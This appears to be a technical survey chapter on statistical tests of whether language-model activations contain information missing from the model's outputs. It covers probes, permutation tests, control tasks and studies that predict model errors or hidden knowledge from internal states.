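### Signals that a sound test can miss

Across all the output views, the plain comparison had given 528 false alarms out of a possible 1,920. Choosing checkpoints by log loss removed all of them. A test that never reports a gain would also give no false alarms, so Liang and colleagues measured sensitivity by replacing the routing numbers with synthetic ones that contained a known amount of information about the labels. They did this for two vision transformers, a Swin and a DeiT, with 20 data sets at each signal strength. The neural probe, with checkpoints chosen by log loss, gave these results.

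| Model | Signal (nats) | Average measured gain (nats) | Plain comparison | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0 | −0.0090 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Swin | 0.005 | −0.0040 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Swin | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DeiT | 0 | −0.0126 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DeiT | 0.005 | −0.0078 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| DeiT | 0.010 | −0.0027 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The measured gain rose by about the size of the signal each time. For example, a signal of 0.005 nats raised the Swin model's gain from −0.0090 to −0.0040. The gain started below zero because fitting the extra inputs introduced errors. The plain comparison requires a gain above zero, so it missed signals too small to offset these errors. The permutation test compares the real gain with gains from permuted data, which fitting errors lower by roughly the same amount.

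Choosing checkpoints by accuracy was no better. For the Swin model, the plain comparison then showed a gain in 16 of 20 data sets with the 0.005-nat signal, but also in 11 of 20 with no signal.

A linear probe made the permutation test more sensitive. With 200 data sets per model, the test detected a signal of 0.002 nats in 43% of cases for one model and 65% for the other, and a signal of 0.005 nats in 96% and 100%. The researchers had implanted a linear signal, which favored the linear probe.

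Even with ideal predictors, detecting a small gain takes many test questions. For a small gain of Δ nats, the standard error with n questions is about √(2Δ/n). An 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 2.5% one-sided level then requires about 16/Δ questions, which is 160 for a gain of 0.1 nats, 3,200 for 0.005 and 16,000 for 0.001. Fitted probes need more questions than this formula suggests. In an earlier simulation by Liang and colleagues with 10,000 cases, a plain comparison of linear probes needed a signal of 0.003 to 0.005 nats to reach 80%, while the formula gives 0.0016. A study with 1,000 questions that finds no gain can therefore rule out large omissions at most.

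### Results on real labels

Liang and colleagues then returned to the real record of right and wrong answers, using 68 trained models in 22 families whose members shared a design, a type of routing and a training data set. When they chose checkpoints by accuracy, the neural probe showed average gains of up to 0.069 nats. If real, a gain of that size would mean the models' answers left out a sizable amount of the information in their internal states.

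The permutation test gave much more modest results. The researchers required a detection in at least two separately trained models from a family. Of 176 combinations of family, probe and output view, 12 met this standard, all in five families of DeiT models. Their average gains were only 0.0012 to 0.0054 nats above those from permuted data.

These results depend on the estimate of q. When the researchers tried two other ways of estimating it, 8 of the 12 combinations survived, in four families. Doubling the number of swapping rounds changed one of eight decisions for the model they checked. None of the 12 combinations met a further requirement that routing beat random numbers on both scores in at least two models. A combination can fail that requirement even when the information is present, because a small gain is hard to establish with 5,000 images. The routing signals of some models may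 well contain a little information that their outputs lack, but there is no longer evidence for most of the apparent 0.069 nats.

### Control tasks

An older safeguard deals with probes that memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, used that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict the tags. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorize each word's tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

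| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorizing random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced memorization with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and is commonly used to prevent memorization, didn't reliably reduce it.

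Accuracy on random tags also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone. Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks are unlike language because they give each word a single tag regardless of context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, offers an alternative that counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, which penalizes probes that are hard to learn.

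Control tasks are harder to build for a model's errors. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words appear in the training and test data. If each question appears only once, no probe can predict its random label better than chance. Researchers could instead give one random label to all questions about the same company or person. A high score would then indicate that the probe can memorize which companies or people the model gets wrong.

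Even a perfectly selective probe may find only information that is also in the output. For example, it could be detecting the model's confidence from the activations. Control tasks help researchers choose a probe, but they can't replace a comparison that includes the output.

### Thousands of predictors and few cases

Economists have the same difficulty when they test markets with thousands of possible predictors. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, simulated a market of 1,000 companies, each with up to nearly 1,000 known characteristics. These characteristics affect dividend growth, but investors don't know by how much. Investors learn from past growth by Bayes' rule, starting from correct beliefs about how large such effects tend to be. Nobody with the same data could forecast better on average. The investors are indifferent to risk, so a share's return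 is their forecast error.

An economist then regresses one period's returns on the characteristics, using a test that should reject efficiency 5% of the time. With more than 500 characteristics, the test rejects efficiency over 90% of the time, even after investors have learned from four periods of roughly a decade each.

The test is detecting real patterns. Suppose a characteristic adds 3 points to growth and the investors' best estimate was 2. Their errors then contain a 1-point effect of that characteristic, which the economist can see afterwards. One such mistake is hard to detect, but hundreds together are easy to detect. The investors still used their information perfectly, because they couldn't have known whether 2 was too low or too high.

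But the expected profit is zero when the economist estimates the pattern in one period and uses it to choose shares in another, so an out-of-sample test still distinguishes efficient investors from inefficient ones. When Martin and Nagel made investors assume that effects were smaller than they were, the out-of-sample profit became positive. Those investors gave their information too little weight; similarly, a model's answer may only partly reflect its activations.

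Martin and Nagel found the same contrast in real US share prices, using 238 predictors based on each share's returns over the previous ten years. In-sample portfolio returns were reliably positive, while out-of-sample returns were much lower and often near zero, especially in recent years.

A probe with 4,000 activation entries and 2,000 training questions has even more predictors per case, so here too only performance on fresh questions is informative. The same is true when choosing among 40 layers, because the layer that scores best on the test questions may do so by luck.

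The comparison with investors fails in two ways. First, the economist in Martin and Nagel's forward test uses only data that investors also had, but a probe scored on fresh questions has learned from thousands of labeled answers that the model may never have seen. The probe's success shows that the activations contain usable information, but not that the model could have learned to use it from its own training data. Giving the model the same labeled examples, in its prompt or by fine-tuning, makes the comparison fairer. Second, the investors keep learning, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so it may repeat an error that any investor would eventually correct.

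### A protocol for a sound test

1. Choose the target, the output view and the smallest gain that would matter before looking at results. Divide 16 by that gain, in nats, to get a minimum number of test questions, and plan for two or three times as many.
2. Use separate questions for training, for choosing layers and checkpoints, and for the final test. Keep rewordings of a question together, and preferably all questions about the same person or company.
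3. Let the output predictor fit curves, and give it the absolute margin as well as the signed one. Train both predictors and choose their checkpoints by log loss.
4. Replace the real labels with random draws from an output-only predictor, run the whole procedure several hundred times and count the false alarms. Then implant a signal of the smallest size that matters and count the detections.
5. Run a conditional permutation test on a short summary of the activations, such as the score of a probe trained on other questions. Liang and colleagues had to estimate q for only 8 to 23 routing numbers, and doing so for thousands of activations would be much harder. Estimating q requires no answer key, so the model can supply as many examples as the researcher can afford to run. A gain from the summary also counts for the full activations, but the lack of one doesn't rule out a gain from the rest.
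6. Report the gain with its interval and both error rates. If there is no detectable gain, report the smallest one that the test would have found at least 80% of the time.

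## Predicting a model's errors from its activations

Few studies of models' errors follow such a strict protocol. Most train a probe to predict whether an answer will be wrong and compare its AUC with that of a simpler predictor, such as the length of the question or the model's own confidence. A high AUC shows that the errors are predictable. Judging whether the answers also omit information requires knowing which inputs the simpler predictor had and what the activations add to its predictions.

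### Spotting an error and knowing the answer

A probe can detect that an answer is wrong without finding the correct answer, so Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested for both in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit additions such as 652 + 185, and recorded its activations just before it wrote the first digit of the sum. They trained some probes to predict from these activations the digit the model would write, and others to predict the correct digit. On a set of additions where the model got the digit wrong about half the time, the best probes of each kind were about 90% accurate or better in the last few layers.

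Sun and colleagues then predicted an error whenever the two kinds of probe disagreed. They also trained a classifier to predict directly whether the model's digit was right. Most of their five detectors exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

When two probes disagree, one of them also supplies a correction, whereas the direct classifier only flags the digit as wrong. If all ten digits are equally likely, ruling one out lowers the uncertainty only from 2.30 to 2.20 nats.

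The probes might have learned to do the addition themselves. To check, the researchers trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these were 88% to 100% accurate. But no probe could predict the sum well until much later layers, and a probe doing the arithmetic should have succeeded as soon as it could read the numbers. The researchers concluded that the later activations probably contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers does not show that the logits lack this information, since the correct digit may have been the model's second choice.

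### Questions that are hard for everyone

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. An error predictor that can only tell easy questions from hard ones has an AUC of 0.74. It needs no access to the model, since a teacher or another model could judge the difficulty just as well. Such a predictor uses public difficulty rather than private knowledge, which only the model's own activations contain.

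A model's answer may not show how hard the question is, for example if the model states 70% confidence for easy and hard questions alike. But if someone can judge the difficulty by reading the question, adding the question to the output view removes the probe's advantage.

Conditional probing tests efficiency directly by giving one predictor both the output and the activations, but many studies only compare the AUCs of two separate predictors, one for each. If the activation predictor has a clearly higher AUC than a well-fitted output predictor, that is evidence that the activations contain information the output lacks, but a lower AUC isn't evidence that they contain none.

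### Can the question or the visible reasoning predict the error?

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In the main task, a set of synthetic logic questions, the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

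In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the line with the final answer. By that point, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in 56% of its answers, so the probe could succeed by checking a stated conclusion. The new test used only the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded answers that had reached a conclusion by then. This left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong.

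| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word frequencies in the text | 0.641 |
| Question's length and number of proof steps | 0.686 |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The probe did much better than token confidence, but DeBERTa, a small language model that saw only the text, did about as well as the probe. DeBERTa's AUC was 0.012 higher than the probe's, with a 95% interval from 0.054 lower to 0.081 higher. However, DeBERTa's result depends on how the answers are labeled, because some answers continue past their first conclusion and give another. When Kirin labeled each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777.

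Kirin also trained a probe on the activations and token confidence together, and it too scored 0.758. This didn't test what activations add to the output, because the method compressed all the inputs together and the few confidence figures had almost no influence beside 24,576 activation entries. The apparent gain of 0.243 was only the difference between two scores. Later tests compressed only the activations.

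The corrected method gave a much smaller gain on 1,164 new questions, all with longer proofs. The baseline now included token confidence and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of proof steps. It had an AUC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 for activations alone. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the questions are divided for cross-validation. The old method would have given a gain of 0.153 on the same data. Difficulty probably explains much of the reduction, but the change in method contributed an unknown part. The baseline was also stronger than a real forecaster's could be, because one of its six facts was which option was correct.

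Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes differences in difficulty. In 73 such pairs from the new questions, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. The baseline did so 52% of the time, close to chance. But a simple word-frequency classifier reached 75%, so the text also contained information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the probe's signal seems to concern timing. Across the 237 available pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion first. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others, which would fit a model that tends to reach conclusions sooner when it is making an error. The effect was not established on school mathematics problems, where the probe was right on 53% of pairs, or on another version of the model, where it was right on 57%. Both intervals include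 50%.

Kirin also had the model finish four answers to each question and gave the baseline the answers' length, token confidence and agreement with one another. Compared with this baseline, adding the early activations did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust, and their remaining advantage was that they were available sooner.

Longer reasoning gives a text classifier more to work with. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compared a hidden-state probe with a text classifier on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solving hard mathematics problems. The classifier used eleven features of the written reasoning, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the answer appeared. The probe's AUC was 0.81 for both models, while the classifier's was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The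 probe's advantage was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was smaller than 0.05, the minimum difference the researchers had decided in advance would count.

They also added the probe's score to the eleven text features, which reliably raised the AUC. This comparison is conditional on those features, so it shows that the activations contain information the features lack. A classifier given the full text might have found more of that information.

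The same study shows how little a prediction of error may reveal about the error. The researchers restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it still reached the right answer. This identified three kinds of failure:

- The model almost never succeeded, even when it started from the beginning.
- The attempt could still have succeeded until a particular step, after which it almost never did.
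- The attempt could have succeeded from every point the researchers tested.

A well-calibrated probe of the larger model still estimated at least a 50% chance of being correct for 81% of the attempts that one step had ruined, and for 47% of the attempts in which success had remained possible throughout. The probe could be calibrated overall because most of the model's answers were right.

Another probe, trained on how often the restarts succeeded, reversed the order and predicted a higher chance of success for the attempts that could still have succeeded. Both probes used the same activations, so a probe's ranking of failures depends on its training as well as on the model.

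The probes also did not reliably find the step where the reasoning went wrong. That step usually came around 70% to 75% of the way through. A rule that guessed a late step using only the length of the reasoning did at least as well as a probe trained for this task in all ten runs on the smaller model. Averaging five such probes beat the rule in one of two training setups, so the activations may contain a little information about where the error is. The labels were also noisy, because they came from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point.

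### Can the model's confidence predict the error?

A model's confidence takes almost no compute to measure, and it is often hard to find a better predictor of the model's errors. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared it with linear probes on 500 trivia questions, measuring confidence as the probability of the model's answer, adjusted for its length.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC |
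|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, by up to 0.101. The paper's text gives six models and a largest gap of 0.157, but those figures don't match its table. The probes fell short even with an advantage, since the table reports each probe's best result from five token positions.

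Roy and colleagues' results show that a developer who can use either the probe or the model's confidence, but not both, should usually choose confidence. They did not combine the two, so we can't tell from their results whether the models' outputs were efficient.

The researchers suggest that a probe is still useful because it can flag a likely error before the model starts to answer. At that point, the probes for the five larger models had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.66. But the model has already computed probabilities for its first token by then, so a baseline could use those probabilities to predict errors equally early.

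They also tried to correct the errors by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They computed the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, then added or subtracted it at six strengths just before the model began to answer. This corrected no errors in any of the seven models. Part of the reason may be that a direction common to all wrong answers cannot specify the right answer to a particular question. Steering at one position may also have been too crude, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently raised the success rate.

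*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) includes an output baseline that works before the model generates its first token. The paper's target was sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than error. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, in a problem that also mentioned the area of the laboratory floor. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10 or 80 square meters, but its probability for that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the two versions.

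The researchers wrote sets of four problems that differed only in a detail of this kind, and used algebra software to confirm that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a set sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log probability of the right answer by at least 0.5 nats. Half of the 140 sets they labeled for Qwen were sensitive.

On 135 of these sets, a linear probe predicted sensitivity with an AUC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly did as well as either, at 0.766. Much of what these predictors detect may therefore be difficulty.

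Mishra and colleagues also tested whether activations improve predictions made from other measurements. They trained a classifier on nine measurements that required no activations, including entropy and the length of the problem, and then added the activations. The AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. This suggests a real gain, but the comparison may overstate how much the activations add. The nine-measurement classifier did worse than entropy alone, even though entropy was one of its inputs, so it had probably fitted noise. The combined predictor's AUC is only 0.045 higher than that of entropy alone.

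In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether claims were true. They looked at the half of each model's answers in which it was most confident, because confidence should be least helpful when a model is confidently wrong. Within that half, they measured how well probes and the model's probability of "Yes" ranked true claims above false ones. One type of probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other was a logistic probe. The table shows the median advantage of each over the model's own probability.

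| Claims | Confident answers that were wrong | Average-difference probe | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements (Geometry of Truth) | 12% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Answers to questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 17% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 18% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Inferences from a premise (RTE) | 26% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | 39% | 0.18 | 0.30 |

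The probes helped most on TruthfulQA, where confident errors were common. On the other datasets, the model's confidence already predicted its errors well, so the probes could add less.

The logistic probe's advantage in AUC also varied widely between models. It never exceeded 0.06 for Llama-405B, the largest, but was 0.44 for Gemma4-31B on TruthfulQA and 0.54 for GPT-J on Geometry of Truth. Since no probe can have an AUC above 1, GPT-J's own AUC must have been about 0.46 or lower, which is worse than guessing. All the models had to answer without written reasoning or their usual chat format, which may have made some of their "Yes" probabilities unusually poor.

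Clearly outperforming this baseline is evidence that the activations contain information that the probability of "Yes" lacks. But that probability is only a small part of the model's output, and Gorbett and colleagues did not train a predictor on the full logits or the text of the claims. The probes also learned from labeled claims, while the models answered without any examples.

### Can another model's activations predict the error?

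Different models tend to fail on the same questions. Gorbett and colleagues found that when two models judged the same false claims, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% of those claims if their errors were independent, but 8% with a correlation of 0.25. The errors of probes were at least as correlated. The researchers think part of the correlation comes from claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions.

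If some questions are hard for models in general, one model's activations should help predict another model's errors. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this idea to separate such public difficulty from a model's private knowledge. Their main models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each one, they trained a probe on its own activations at the end of a question to predict whether its answer would be right. They then trained probes to predict the same thing from the other models' activations on the same question. If only public difficulty matters, these probes should predict just as well.

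On the full test sets, other models' activations mostly predicted a model's errors as well as its own did. On factual questions, Qwen's and Llama's own activations had no reliable advantage. Gemma's had a small advantage, but they were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better. On mathematics, no model's own activations had an advantage.

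Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models made private knowledge hard to detect. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe of Llama that detected only whether Llama would answer correctly would therefore also predict Gemma's result for about 80% of factual questions.

The researchers therefore kept the probes they had trained on all questions but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, this left 1,588 to 2,320 for each pair of models. The table comes from an analysis that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, and shows the AUC advantage of a model's own activations over the best alternative. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

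| Model | Mintaka (factual) | TriviaQA (factual) | HotpotQA (factual) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.000 | 0.022* | 0.015* | −0.009 |

A model's own activations usually predicted its errors better than other models' activations did on factual questions, but never on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, other models' activations did better in most layers.

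The researchers summarize the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the AUC rose from about 0.50 to 0.53. Where there was a factual advantage, the figures imply AUCs of only about 0.5 to 0.57, even for a model's own activations. These are averages over layers, and the best single layer gave larger advantages, up to 0.081. Even so, private knowledge at this stage only weakly predicted which of two models would be right.

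Choosing questions by their outcome also makes the other model's activations worse predictors. When Llama's activations indicate that Llama will succeed, a probe trained on all questions predicts a higher chance of success for Gemma too. But on questions where the two models disagree, Gemma is then more likely to fail. Gemma's own activations could therefore predict its errors better than Llama's do, even if they contained nothing private. This bias arises only if Llama's activations contain information specific to Llama, so the result is still evidence that some models have private knowledge. However, the size of the advantage is a less reliable measure of how much any one model has.

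The pattern across layers supports a role for memory. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the tested layers, and then tended to grow. Models learn somewhat different facts from their training data, and earlier research found that they retrieve those facts in these middle layers.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. On the three factual sets, probes kept 54% to 75% of the amount by which their AUC had exceeded 0.5, the chance level. Much of the signal may therefore come from the model's familiarity with the people and things in the question. Some of that familiarity is shared across models, since every model is likely to know about famous people, and some depends on what a particular model has learned.

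The lack of an advantage in mathematics has at least two explanations. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematics problem makes it hard, and that this affects all models in much the same way. Another explanation is that their probes read the activations before the model had written any of its working, which could run to 2,048 tokens, so those activations could not have contained a slip that happened later. On factual questions, answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the retrieval that decided the result probably happened much closer to the point where the probe read the activations.

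None of these comparisons included the model's output. If a model's activations contain signs of an error that another model's activations lack, its output may already reflect them by assigning the answer a low probability. To test this, researchers could train a predictor on the model's output together with the other model's activations, then check whether adding the model's own activations lowers log loss on all questions, including those where the models agree. Using all questions would also avoid the handicap of choosing them by their outcome.

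## Comparing internal and external scores on factual questions

A probe can use a question's difficulty to predict an error, but not to choose between two answers to that question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues therefore had the probe rank many candidate answers to the same question, and compared its ranking with rankings based on the model's output probabilities.

### Knowledge as a ranking

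Gekhman and colleagues define K for a question as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counting as failures. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K = 1 and 0 otherwise. The average of K* over questions is the share of questions for which every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

On the eight pairs from the Volvo B58 question, the probe and the three external scores in the study compare as follows.

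| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | K | K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Probe on activations | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The length adjustment replaces an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. It raises the right answer, "Volvo", from 0.012 to 0.110, and the wrong answer, "BMW Group", from 0.001 to 0.114. "BMW Group" gains more because it has more tokens. It now scores higher than "Volvo", so the adjusted score ranks one fewer pair correctly.

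K depends only on the order of the candidates, so a misplaced threshold can't lower it. This rules out one common explanation for a gap between a probe and a model's answers.

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

average K (internal score) > highest average K of any external score + Δ

An internal score can use the model's activations, while an external score can use only the model's output probabilities. The margin Δ is meant to exclude differences that could be due to chance.

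### The main result

The study used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. The candidates for each question were the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. For the 64% of questions where the samples did not include the dataset's answer, the researchers added it.

The researchers used another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to label each candidate as correct or incorrect. They checked 1,080 of the labels by hand and estimated that over 99% of all labels were right. Most candidates were obviously wrong, however, and about 9% of the answers labeled correct for questions about manufacturers were incorrect. Such errors matter most for K*, which a single wrong label can change from 1 to 0.

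The probe had a higher K and K* than all three external scores for every combination of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the average implies a gap of roughly 50% for Mistral. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40%, as does a rise from 0.25 to 0.35.

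The probability of "True" was always the best external score. Llama's gap was small mainly because this score did well, and the other two external scores were much further behind the probe. A model can therefore recognize, when asked, much of what it fails to produce.

### Answers the model never generated

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. For 7.2% of questions, the model also sampled no correct answer in any wording and gave the true answer a probability below 1%. This stricter count excludes the bus question, because the model sometimes sampled "Volvo".

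Luck is an unlikely explanation for most of these cases. The paper's counts imply more than 200 distinct candidates for a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the true answer first. But the model may still be able to generate an answer that never appeared in the samples, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The model's output can also contain information about an answer it never generated, as the high probability of "True" for "Volvo Buses" showed.

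A probe that ranks answers well could also help a model choose among its own samples. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, with 30 samples per question. For some types of error, choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. Some of these types included only questions the model usually got wrong, so its accuracy without the probe was bound to be low. They also found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely beat logit-based scores on another.

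Gekhman and colleagues repeated the exercise with 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Answer chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
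| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points on average, a relative gain of 12%, and on the most probable sample by 1.4 points. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, at 1.0 point over greedy decoding. K depends on the order of the whole list, whereas this task depends only on the top answer. The comparison leaves out the probability of "True", so it does not show whether selecting answers by the best external score would have worked as well as using the probe.

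### A trained probe against untrained scores

The researchers argue that a single probe is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge, because they only need to show that it exists. This is true of the internal side of their definition, but the external side is a maximum over all possible scores, and trying three scores gives only a lower bound on it. A better external score would shrink the 40% gap by an unknown amount.

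No model could meet the definition if it were taken literally, because an unrestricted external score, like the ideal predictors discussed earlier, could recover the question from the output probabilities and reach a K of 1. A useful comparison has to restrict the internal and external scores to the same kind of predictor, such as a linear one, and train both on the same examples.

In this study only the probe was trained, while the external scores were fixed formulas. The labeled examples could have taught the probe how the dataset names a company or how specific an answer should be, as well as how to read what the model knows. A linear predictor trained on the logits would have had the same advantage. The third external score would have had some of it if the prompt asking whether an answer is correct had included labeled examples.

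Training might not close the gap completely. On the bus question, "BMW" scores higher than "Volvo" on all three external measures, so no combination that increases with each score can rank the pair correctly. But the three scores use only a small part of the output, and the other logits might distinguish the two answers.

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, show that a fixed formula can miss useful information. If a model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.5, the other half may belong to one rival token or be spread over many, and a formula that uses only the chosen token's probability treats the two cases alike. They trained a small transformer, with about a million parameters, on the largest probabilities at each step and the probability and rank of the chosen token. It detected hallucinations better than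 all the baselines they tested. The task was to judge whole responses, so the result does not show what K such a predictor would reach. In a different task, verifying logical conclusions, Villuri and colleagues found that the models' logits already contained most of what a probe could detect.

Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to make sure that the probe measured the model's knowledge. They chose questions that are hard to guess, such as who a person's spouse is, which has far more possible answers than the roughly 200 for a country's capital. They also kept test facts out of the training examples. For instance, they checked that nobody named in a training question about a marriage was the answer to a test question, since "A is married to B" also reveals whom B married.

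The researchers trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, which was their most distinctive step. In an ordinary collection of model answers, most correct answers come from questions the model can usually answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't, so a probe could separate them just by detecting whether the question is familiar. The researchers explain this risk but did not test whether ordinary training would have caused this problem in their experiment.

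Using wrong answers that the model generated was meant to keep the probe from simply learning which answers the model is likely to give. The 9% result suggests this worked, because a probe that only measured likelihood would have given low ranks to answers the model never generated. The probe also performed about as well with the prompt that asks whether an answer is correct, so the difference in prompts does not explain its advantage over the probability of "True".

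A probe could still raise its score somewhat by preferring names written in the dataset's style. The correct training examples were greedy answers that matched the dataset's answer exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. The true answers that the researchers added to the test also came from the dataset. A classifier given only the question and the candidate answer's text would measure this effect. Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible answer did at least as well as probes when models generated their own answers, although they studied logic rather than facts.

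### Multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same activations, taken just before the model chose an option. A "knowledge probe" predicted the right option, and a "prediction probe" predicted the option the model would choose. The table shows the models' accuracy and how many percentage points the knowledge probe added.

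| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 58.8% | 21.3 | 56.7% | 19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 9.3 | 59.9% | 29.3 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about religion) | 79.6% | 0.7 | 67.6% | 10.6 |
| BBH (algorithmic puzzles) | 51.0% | 4.4 | 45.1% | 5.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 2.5 | 32.6% | 4.1 |
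| MMLU (humanities) | 59.9% | 2.6 | 58.6% | 3.4 |
| MMLU (science and engineering) | 65.2% | 0.2 | 54.7% | 0.2 |
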